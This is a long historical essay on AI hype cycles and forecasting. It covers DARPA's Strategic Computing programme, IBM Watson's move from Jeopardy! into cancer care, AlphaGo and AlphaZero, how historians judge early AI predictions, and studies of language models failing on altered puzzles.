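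Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest history of the DARPA programme. Haigh quotes their conclusion that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to numerical computing. The book's chapter on AI is about the search for a "generic expert system" and includes a section called "The Failure to Connect". *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that many of the programme's goals may have been premature.

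Roland and Shiman had unusual access to the people involved, but their evidence has gaps. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they had finished, and it never gave them all the records they asked for. They also found that veterans of the programme disagreed about what its goals had been, which makes it hard to say how far Strategic Computing failed and how far its managers' goals changed.

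The late 1980s fit the familiar story of hype and collapse better than the 1970s do, because sponsors had paid for specific capabilities and withdrew when many of those capabilities did not appear. Budget cuts, high maintenance costs and cheaper general-purpose computers also contributed to the collapse. The historians do not blame it on any forecast based on a game. EURISKO's wins helped to establish Lenat's reputation, but his main argument for Cyc was that EURISKO had stopped producing new ideas.

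The collapse also tests Haigh's evidence about the 1970s. His count of how often books mention "artificial intelligence", which rose through that decade, fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 the phrase was less than a third as common as at its peak. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and, Haigh reports, reached its lowest point in about 1999. Because these measures of interest fell after a real winter began, their growth in the 1970s is more convincing. But the count of book mentions reacted slowly, so it could have missed a short fall in funding.

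Even this winter was not universal. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Research that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

### Who pays for AI now

Governments paid for much of the 1980s boom, and a few officials could end a programme by changing their priorities. Today most of the money comes from private investors and customers, and the sums are far larger. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026), nearly 17 times what DARPA planned to spend on Strategic Computing in five years, without adjusting for inflation. But the company also had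 an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so it still depends on investors, and many of them have become nervous. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Sales have held up much better. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, Xinhua, November 2026). Expert system companies never had customers on this scale. Still, about 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres, and many of their owners are building for demand they expect later, so a lasting loss of confidence among investors could reduce sales as well as share prices.

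## Watson and AlphaGo: two game victories with different sequels

In January 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM then spent billions of dollars trying to turn the technology into a medical business, in one of the largest commercial attempts to bring AI into hospitals. Five years later AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its methods later helped computers prove mathematical theorems.

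### How Watson answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to press a buzzer after the host reads a clue. A right answer wins the clue's value and a wrong one loses it. Watson had about three seconds to find an answer and decide whether to buzz in (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, *Building Watson*, 2010). Watson had no internet connection during play and relied on stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books.

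Watson first analysed the clue, looking especially for a word that named the type of answer. For a clue about a chess "maneuver" involving two pieces of the same colour, the answer had to be a manoeuvre, in this case castling. The team found 2,500 answer types in 20,000 clues, far too many to write rules for each.

The program then searched its texts and turned the results into several hundred candidate answers. For about 85 per cent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. For the rest, no later step could recover it. A quick filter reduced the list to about 100.

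Next, Watson looked for evidence for each candidate answer. For a clue about who had received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, it found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Counting the words that the clue and the sentence shared could not separate the two men, because the sentence names both. Another scoring program compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, and rated Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned. Watson had more than 50 scoring programs, which checked things such as dates, places and the reliability of the source.

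Finally, Watson combined the scores into a single confidence figure for each answer. The team had trained this step on old clues with known answers, so that it gave more weight to the scores that had proved reliable. If the confidence is p and the clue is worth v dollars, answering gains on average:

p × v − (1 − p) × v = (2p − 1) × v

Answering a $1,000 clue gains $600 on average at 80 per cent confidence and loses $200 on average at 40 per cent. Watson's actual rule for buzzing also depended on the state of the game.

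The table shows how the system improved, with human winners for comparison.

| Player | Clues answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's previous system, after four weeks of adaptation | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row | 62% | 92% |

The human figures understate how many answers people knew, because contestants could answer only if they buzzed first. Watson needed two hours per clue on one processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 cores. By 2010 Watson was winning 64 per cent of practice games against former contestants. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, dates the final victory to 14 January 2011, a month before the broadcast.

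Ferrucci's team had also tested the system on questions from TREC, a research competition in answering factual questions. In 2008, without any changes, it got about 35 per cent right. After the team spent a few weeks adding parts built for TREC and retraining the scoring on TREC questions, it got more than 60 per cent. This was evidence that the design could be adapted to another task, but the new task was also a set of short factual questions with known answers.

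### What IBM promised medicine

The day after the victory, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. IBM (2011) announced a medical research agreement with the speech-software company Nuance and expected the first products within 18 to 24 months. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that Ferrucci warned colleagues that Watson was built to predict answers for a quiz and might fail a second-grade reading test. They listened politely, but he recalled that his warning "wasn't the marketing message."

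IBM launched a cancer product on about that schedule, though with other partners. In early 2013, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work* described a system that had taken in two million pages from journals and clinical trials. It could supposedly search 1.5 million patient records and offer doctors treatment options in seconds. Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, called health care the company's "moon shot".

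Watson for Oncology, which grew out of this work with Memorial Sloan Kettering, worked differently from the quiz program. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news organisation STAT, found that the product's recommendations came entirely from training by the hospital's doctors. The system searched the literature only for studies to display beside a recommendation. STAT's reporters watched three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers decide what it should advise for bladder cancer that persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy, a case where the doctors had to choose a recommendation with little evidence.

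IBM had in effect returned to the expert system, with the same maintenance problem DEC had with XCON. After nearly six years of work, the product covered seven types of cancer. When one conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer within a week, the doctors had to add new literature and cases to the system. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, said that updating it had "been a struggle".

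### How the cancer product did in hospitals

By the time of STAT's investigation, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two of the hospitals that had adopted it were American. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. At one of the American hospitals, in Florida, the system recommended a chemotherapy that the doctors had already chosen. One South Korean surgeon could not understand why it sometimes suggested a certain drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed was about patients whose cancer had reached them.

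Most research on the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. The Indian and Thai results below come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, which lists earlier comparisons. The figure for 175 patients comes from *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*.

| Cases | Agreement with doctors |
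|---|---|
| Denmark, one hospital | About 33% |
| 175 patients with colorectal cancer | 66.9% |
| Thailand, past cases of nine cancers | 81% |
| India, colon cancer | 81.0% |
| India, lung cancer | 96.4% |

Watson for Oncology reproduced the preferences of one American hospital, so its rates of agreement with doctors elsewhere mainly measure how closely those doctors followed similar practices. A Danish hospital rejected the system partly because it relied too heavily on American studies. In China, the main reason for disagreement was cost. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies of 2,463 patients, but it also measured agreement. Agreement does not show whether patients lived longer, and STAT found that IBM had run no clinical trials to find out.

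The product probably helped most where specialists were scarce. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the system's advice nearly 100 per cent of the time. Doctors in India and Taiwan said the system saved them time. This help was useful, but much less than IBM had advertised.

A separate project came closer to what IBM had promised. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted a bedside adviser that could read patients' records and the research literature. The project leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT that the abbreviations, errors and differing styles in medical records made them much harder to read than anyone had expected. According to Lohr, the hospital then changed its records system and Watson could no longer access the patient data. MD Anderson gave up after spending $62 million. CIO reports that almost $40 million of that went to IBM. The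 university's audit covered how the hospital bought these services, so it is poor evidence of how well the technology worked.

### The sale of the health business

IBM itself spent far more, buying health technology and data companies for more than $4 billion in about a year, according to Fortune (2016). By mid-2021 it had dropped both Watson for Oncology and a related genetics product. In January 2022 Francisco Partners (2022), an investment firm, announced that it would buy the health business's data and analytics assets. Miliard's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to Francisco Partners* cites a reported price of more than $1 billion. The assets included databases and medical imaging software that IBM had acquired by buying other companies, so the price is a poor measure of the quiz technology's value.

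Some of Watson's abilities carried over to simpler work. In 2021, for Lohr's article, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared IBM's language software with Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's on tasks such as finding names in a text and judging whether a sentence was positive. IBM's software did as well or better. Companies were using it mostly for routine jobs such as answering customers' questions.

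IBM's experience fits the familiar story of hype and collapse better than the history of chess does, because a game victory led directly to promises and losses. But the damage was mostly limited to IBM. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes Google, Facebook and Microsoft putting billions of dollars into neural networks during the same decade. Investors who doubted Watson had other AI projects to support.

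### Forecasts for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast. He said it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at the game, but AlphaGo did so less than 19 years later.

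Hut was not a Go programmer, but he had good reasons to doubt that chess methods would work in Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. By the newspaper's figures, searching 14 plies ahead in chess with pruning requires examining up to 60 billion positions. At Deep Blue's speed, that search takes about five minutes, while one of the same depth in Go would have taken a year and a half. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the Go search would have taken until about 2032 to come down to five minutes.

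Even that would not have been enough, because nobody had a good evaluation function for Go. Counting pieces works roughly in chess, but in Go one stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, and experts judge these groups by recognising patterns. David Fotland therefore hand-coded about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas into his program, which was one of the best. Hut said a reasonably intelligent beginner could still beat any program after a few months of play.

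*Forget chess*, an article on the chess news site ChessBase, disagreed about the method, saying brute force would probably succeed first. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, also expected brute force to work. In 2007 he predicted that a Go program would reach world-champion strength within ten years.

By then Go programs had begun to improve through a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. To judge a position, the program finishes the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counts the wins, rather than scoring the position with a formula. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well.

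Handicaps gave a rough measure of progress. A program beat a professional with a nine-stone head start in 2008, and another did so with four stones in 2012. In 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, still needed four. Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014) reprinted part of a *Wired* article that called expert Go one of AI's great unsolved riddles. Coulom told *Wired* that winning without a handicap might take ten years, though he disliked making predictions.

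| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | A hundred years or more | Over 80 years too late |
| Hsu | 2007 | Within ten years, by brute force | Right about the date, wrong about the method |
| Coulom | 2014 | Perhaps ten years | About eight years too late |

Coulom's estimate was a reasonable within-task extrapolation. Programs had gained five stones in six years but none in the last two. He and Hut underestimated the pace of progress mainly because they did not allow for a new method. Hut's error was larger because progress seemed to depend on programmers describing human judgement by hand. Hsu also expected an old method to continue but was much more optimistic about it.

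In December 2014, researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere published a neural network that chose Go moves without any search. It picked the same move as a strong human player 55 per cent of the time and beat GNU Go, an older search program, in 97 per cent of their games. Forecasters who saw this result had good reason to shorten Coulom's ten-year estimate.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then trained a second version by having it play itself. DeepMind used these self-play games to train a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position.

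AlphaGo's policy network made the search narrower by directing it to promising moves, and its value network made the search shallower by judging positions long before the end of the game. Shannon described a program of this general kind in 1950, which he called Type B. AlphaGo learned from examples which moves to examine, whereas earlier programmers had written rules of thumb for choosing them.

At each point in the tree, the program followed the move with the highest total of two numbers. One was the move's average result so far. The other was a bonus for moves that the policy network favoured but the search had seldom tried. Leaving out a constant that DeepMind used to adjust the bonus, the formula is:

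total = average result + probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here is an example with invented numbers, after 100 visits to a position:

| Move | Probability from policy network | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Move A has the best average, but AlphaGo tries B next because it has tried B much less often. Suppose B leads to a new position that the value network rates at 0.66, and a quick playout from there ends in a win, which counts as 1. AlphaGo averages the two to get 0.83, which raises B's average from 0.50 to about 0.52. After many thousands of such steps, it plays the move it has tried most often.

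Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Lee Sedol studied the games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He may have judged those games soundly, but the program had another five months to improve before it played him.

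The match took place in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. In the second game it played a move that, according to its policy network, a human player had about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. The search rated the move highly anyway, so the program was doing more than copying its human examples. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, which left little doubt that machines had overtaken people at Go.

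In 2016 AlphaGo could play only Go, and a forecaster could learn little about translation or medicine from its win alone. The New York Times had suggested in 1997 that such a victory would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing".

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In October 2017, DeepMind introduced a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, without human examples. Two months later it announced AlphaZero, which used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero began with the rules of each game and random play.

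AlphaZero used a single network to suggest moves and estimate the result. During each game, the search usually found better moves than the network had suggested. DeepMind then adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network guided the next round of games. Samuel had also used a search to correct a program's judgement, but he had to supply the features the program measured.

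AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing six and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. These figures don't include the computation used to train AlphaZero, which took thousands of specialised chips. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so the network that had mastered Go could not play chess.

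### What carried over to science and mathematics

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of direct reuse outside games. In a proof checker such as Lean, a program can treat the statements left to prove as a position and each logical step as a move. It wins when the checker accepts the proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's method of learning with a language model, and practised on millions of problems. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 out of 42, which was silver-medal level, although people had translated the problems into formal language and some solutions took days.

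Later progress owed less to AlphaZero. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini, a general language model, scored 35 points at the Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. In 2026 AI from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had worked on Go, settled the invariant subspace problem and long-standing questions about linear programming. These models learn first from huge amounts of human writing. Many then practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which resembles AlphaZero's training. Still, the link from Go to these proofs is much less direct than the link from Go to AlphaProof.

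After AlphaGo's match with Lee, DeepMind turned to predicting the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments did. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for this work.

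AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and from related proteins in other species. It did not use AlphaGo's self-play or game-tree search. DeepMind built both systems, drawing on its experience with large neural networks, Google's computers and money, and probably some confidence from AlphaGo. Someone who concluded from AlphaGo that DeepMind was likely to solve another hard problem would have been right about the organisation, but AlphaGo's method gave little reason to expect success with proteins.

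The match may also have affected spending elsewhere. The Computer History Museum cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called it China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that it led China to put billions of dollars into AI. But China had other reasons to invest, and Lee's argument does not show how much the country would have spent without the match.

### StarCraft and Dota

AlphaZero's method did not transfer easily even to some other games. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, players act continuously, cannot see the whole map and have far more possible actions than in Go. The researchers who worked on them used self-play but not AlphaZero's tree search.

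OpenAI's system for Dota, a game between teams of five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Each side could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. The system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games, but a few teams found ways to beat it.

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft first from human games and then by playing against many versions of itself, so that it could still beat older strategies. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official European server in 2019, which is below world-champion level. DeepMind trained separate networks for the game's three races.

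These results were impressive, but neither trained system could play the other's game, and each needed an enormous amount of simulated practice. The general training methods applied more widely than the trained systems did. OpenAI reused its game player's learning algorithm and much of its software to train a robot hand to turn a block. This training also took place in simulation, and OpenAI had to vary the simulated conditions widely so that the skill would work in the real world.

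### What people could have known beforehand

IBM's executives had good evidence of Watson's limits before they promised anything to hospitals. The 2010 paper described a system that depended on thousands of old clues with agreed answers, and on texts that contained the answer to most of them. The test on TREC questions had shown that even a closely related task required new parts and retraining. In cancer care, there is often no agreed answer to train on, and a wrong recommendation is far more serious than losing a few hundred dollars in a game. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended starting with narrow tests, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug, but he told Lohr, "I was told I didn't understand."

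AlphaGo was harder to judge in March 2016. It had learned only one game, from human examples, although DeepMind had shown a year earlier that a simpler learning method could master many Atari video games. AlphaZero provided much better evidence at the end of 2017, because the same algorithm succeeded at three board games. A forecaster could then have looked for other tasks with exact rules, an automatic test of success and room for unlimited practice. Formal proof met those conditions, but cancer treatment did not, because a doctor cannot treat the same patient a thousand times to see which drug works best. This reasoning would have missed protein structure prediction, where DeepMind succeeded with a different method.

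## How historians have judged the early forecasts

Some of the most famous quotations from early AI forecasters are unreliable, which matters to anyone who blames AI's setbacks on their forecasts. Muehlhauser compared histories of AI for Open Philanthropy, and found many of the original forecasts and read them in context. He had often heard the argument that people have always over-hyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. He concluded that optimism did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

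### The Life article

In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, the robot at SRI. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky said it could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would teach itself to genius level within months. Darrach added that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable a little wishful and often said they would need 15 years.

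Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told the writer Pamela McCorduck that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, but the team was changing computers during his visit and never showed him anything. Darrach also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although Daniel Crevier wrote in his history of AI that it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

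Minsky may still have said it, but an article with so many errors is poor evidence for a quotation he denied. His later account of his views is also uncertain. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981.

Minsky's own publications are safer evidence of his optimism. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. The first early steps he listed were machines that play games and machines that learn to play them. He was therefore forecasting progress on other tasks based partly on games, and his forecast failed on any ordinary reading of "a generation".

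### Simon's forecast of 1960

Three years after his chess prediction, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with general human ability, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problem and serving customers face to face.

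But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an hour a machine can process 50 invoices or dig two trenches, and a person can process five invoices or dig one trench. The machine is faster at both jobs, but it could process 25 invoices in the time it takes to dig a trench, while a person could process only five in the time they take to dig one. A company with a limited number of machines would therefore use them for invoices and pay people to dig. Read this way, Simon expected people to keep working at jobs that machines could also do. This context makes his forecast less alarming for workers, though he was still predicting nearly as much from the technology.

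Thomas Haigh reads Simon more harshly. In his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he quotes Simon as writing in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations." Simon also expected that within a decade they would duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities.

However, Haigh overstated Simon's forecast in his February 2025 column for Communications of the ACM, where he wrote that Simon had predicted "general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade". Simon's forecast was badly wrong, but in the passages that Haigh and Muehlhauser quote, he described machines that could match people, and he allowed about 20 years for them to do the full range of work.

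### How typical the optimists were

Simon and Minsky were prominent, but there is little evidence that most of their colleagues agreed with them. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Most early AI papers did not mention how soon machines might reach human ability. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

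Some who did write were openly uncertain. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own until 1980. He hoped people and computers would work closely together for about 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Licklider soon became the first head of ARPA's computing office and funded MIT generously. So at least one of early AI's most important sponsors did not need a firm promise of quick success.

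Others revised their forecasts. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his central date 16 years later, expecting an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

The earliest known survey is from 1972. Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

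| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Nearly three-quarters of the scientists expected to wait more than 20 years, and the largest group expected to wait more than 50. That group was right, since no computer had reached this level by 2022. The survey did not ask how confident people were. It also came near the end of the optimistic period, so opinion may have been more hopeful in 1960. But it suggests that the scientists who told James Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s were in a minority.

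### Whether chess led the field astray

Muehlhauser thinks chess may explain part of the early optimism. He quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that young AI scientists in the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The scientists thought they could find these principles in chess and then apply them elsewhere, so they had reason to treat progress in chess as progress towards everything else.

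Ensmenger focuses more on how chess affected AI research. He starts from the historian Robert Kohler's work on *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that became geneticists' standard laboratory animal. The fly suited some kinds of research better than others, so studies of inheritance flourished while geneticists neglected the development of embryos. Ensmenger argues that choosing chess narrowed AI in a similar way.

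The comparison of chess to fruit flies may have begun as an excuse. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, recalled hearing it from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, probably during a 1966 match by telegraph between Stanford and Kronrod's institute in Moscow. He thought Kronrod may have used it to answer physicists who complained that a chess match was using their computer time. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965 and says Simon was the first to publish the comparison, in 1973.

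Chess already had much of what an experimental science needs: a notation for recording games, a large literature to test programs against, a rating system and tournaments with agreed rules. Minimax then spread quickly because it was easy to program and tolerated mistakes. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could also improve the scoring formula without changing the rest of the program.

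Ensmenger argues that these advantages drew researchers towards winning tournaments and away from studying how people think. Minimax won, but researchers learned little about intelligence from it. He compares this to genetics never getting beyond mapping the fruit fly's chromosomes. McCarthy made much the same complaint in *Science* after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. He imagined that geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, and wrote that the main result would have been "very fast fruit flies".

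This criticism fits Deep Blue well, but research on other games much less well. Arthur Samuel's work on checkers contained an early form of temporal-difference learning. Go programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search, and AlphaZero's method of learning board games later helped a program prove theorems. Ensmenger reported in 2011 that some researchers hoped Go would produce more general ideas than chess, because brute force did not work on it, and their hope proved correct.

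AI would not necessarily have advanced faster if researchers had chosen Go in the 1960s. AlphaGo needed hardware that nobody had then, and an early Go program would more likely have depended on hand-written patterns, as David Fotland's program still did in 1997.

Ensmenger's claim that chess dominated AI also needs better evidence. He cites hundreds of papers, thousands of programs and the game's prominence in books about AI. These show that chess was popular, but not how many researchers would otherwise have worked on something more useful. The big American programmes of the 1970s and 1980s funded work on speech, self-driving vehicles and military planning. Counting AI researchers and grants by subject would test his claim much better.

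### Where the histories disagree

Part of the disagreement about early AI comes from the sources that different writers used.

| Writers | Main evidence | Main explanation for the disappointments |
|---|---|---|
| McCorduck, Crevier and Nils Nilsson, who took part in AI or knew its founders well | Interviews, memories and knowledge of the programs | The problems were much harder than researchers had expected |
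| Professional historians such as Ensmenger, Agar, Haigh, and Roland and Shiman | Archives, official records, interviews and membership figures | Research habits, sponsors' aims and pressure to promise results |
| Muehlhauser, a forecasting analyst | Original forecasts, surveys and other people's histories | A few outspoken optimists underestimated the problem, and later writers exaggerated their claims |

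These explanations can all be partly true. Crevier wrote that the methods of the 1960s and early 1970s worked only on simplified problems in restricted areas. That explains why the forecasts failed, but not why researchers made them so confidently or why sponsors believed them.

Haigh argues that early AI laboratories needed expensive computers and had little to sell, so they depended on a few rich sponsors and had to persuade them that great success was close. Patrick Winston's recollection of his time at MIT supports this. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In that case the shortage of money came before the hype, not after it as in the familiar story. But ARPA did not ask its favoured laboratories for specific results in the 1960s, so contacts may have mattered more to them than promises.

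Ensmenger disagrees with the familiar story in another way. He writes that computer chess tournaments were particularly valuable to AI in the late 1970s because they let researchers show steady progress after the Lighthill report had reduced funding worldwide. On this account, games helped the field through a bad period instead of causing it. However, he cites Crevier for the worldwide cut, and Haigh's evidence that AI grew throughout the 1970s casts doubt on whether that cut happened.

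The histories also disagree about Hubert Dreyfus. McCorduck's book gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus knew little about AI and that researchers were right to ignore him. Crevier thought many of Dreyfus's criticisms were correct. Muehlhauser then read Dreyfus's 1965 report and judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", at least about the methods of the 1960s. He admitted he could not know whether the report would have persuaded him at the time, because he already knew how the next 50 years had gone.

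### Haigh's argument about chatbots

In the February 2025 column, Haigh compared Simon with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) within four or five years. He noted that Elon Musk expected it within one or two.

Haigh has also written a book, *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*, about how people have applied the name "artificial intelligence" to one technology after another. He tried out some of its material in his columns. *Thomas Haigh*, a profile on the website of the German arts centre ZKM, lists the book as forthcoming from MIT Press. Haigh's own *Vita* includes work published in 2026 but does not yet list the book.

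The theme of Haigh's book makes the comparison with Simon less useful. In *AI History Project*, his account of how the book came about, Haigh writes that there is "very little technical continuity" between the things people have called AI since the 1950s. If he is right, Simon's failure is evidence that AI researchers tend to be optimistic, but weak evidence about what neural networks can do. Haigh got some separate evidence about that by testing ChatGPT.

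Haigh tested ChatGPT with the Monty Hall problem. In this game-show puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to show a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises your chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching would not help. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, even in a version where the host had already revealed the car. Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was "just faking it", reproducing a familiar answer without working out the problem.

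That test used only six puzzles and one chatbot, but researchers found the same weakness in other models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on school-level problems before and after small changes. The scores of leading reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, often fell by more than 60 per cent. The models might have taken the changes for typing errors, so the researchers also told them to answer each question exactly as written. With this instruction, one model's score on the altered problems rose only from 18 to 23 per cent. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions.

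Two studies from June 2026 tested newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed 30 riddles so that the obvious answer was correct. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) compared 50 textbook probability problems with 20 that tend to mislead intuition.

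| Who answered | Original riddles or textbook problems | Altered riddles or misleading problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, riddles | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people, riddles | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Eight models, each tested in two ways, probability | 96% | 59% |

Fascendini and colleagues also found direct evidence that memorization was part of the problem. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue. When a model could recite the rest, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

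One of the probability problems resembles Haigh's test. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, and you want to win the golden sheep. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. You choose a door, and he opens another at random from those that hide a sheep. You see the ordinary sheep behind it.

| Behind your door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
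|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The host shows the ordinary sheep in half of all games, and in two-thirds of those the golden sheep is behind your own door, so keeping your door is the better choice. Several models gave the answer to the famous version, which is to switch.

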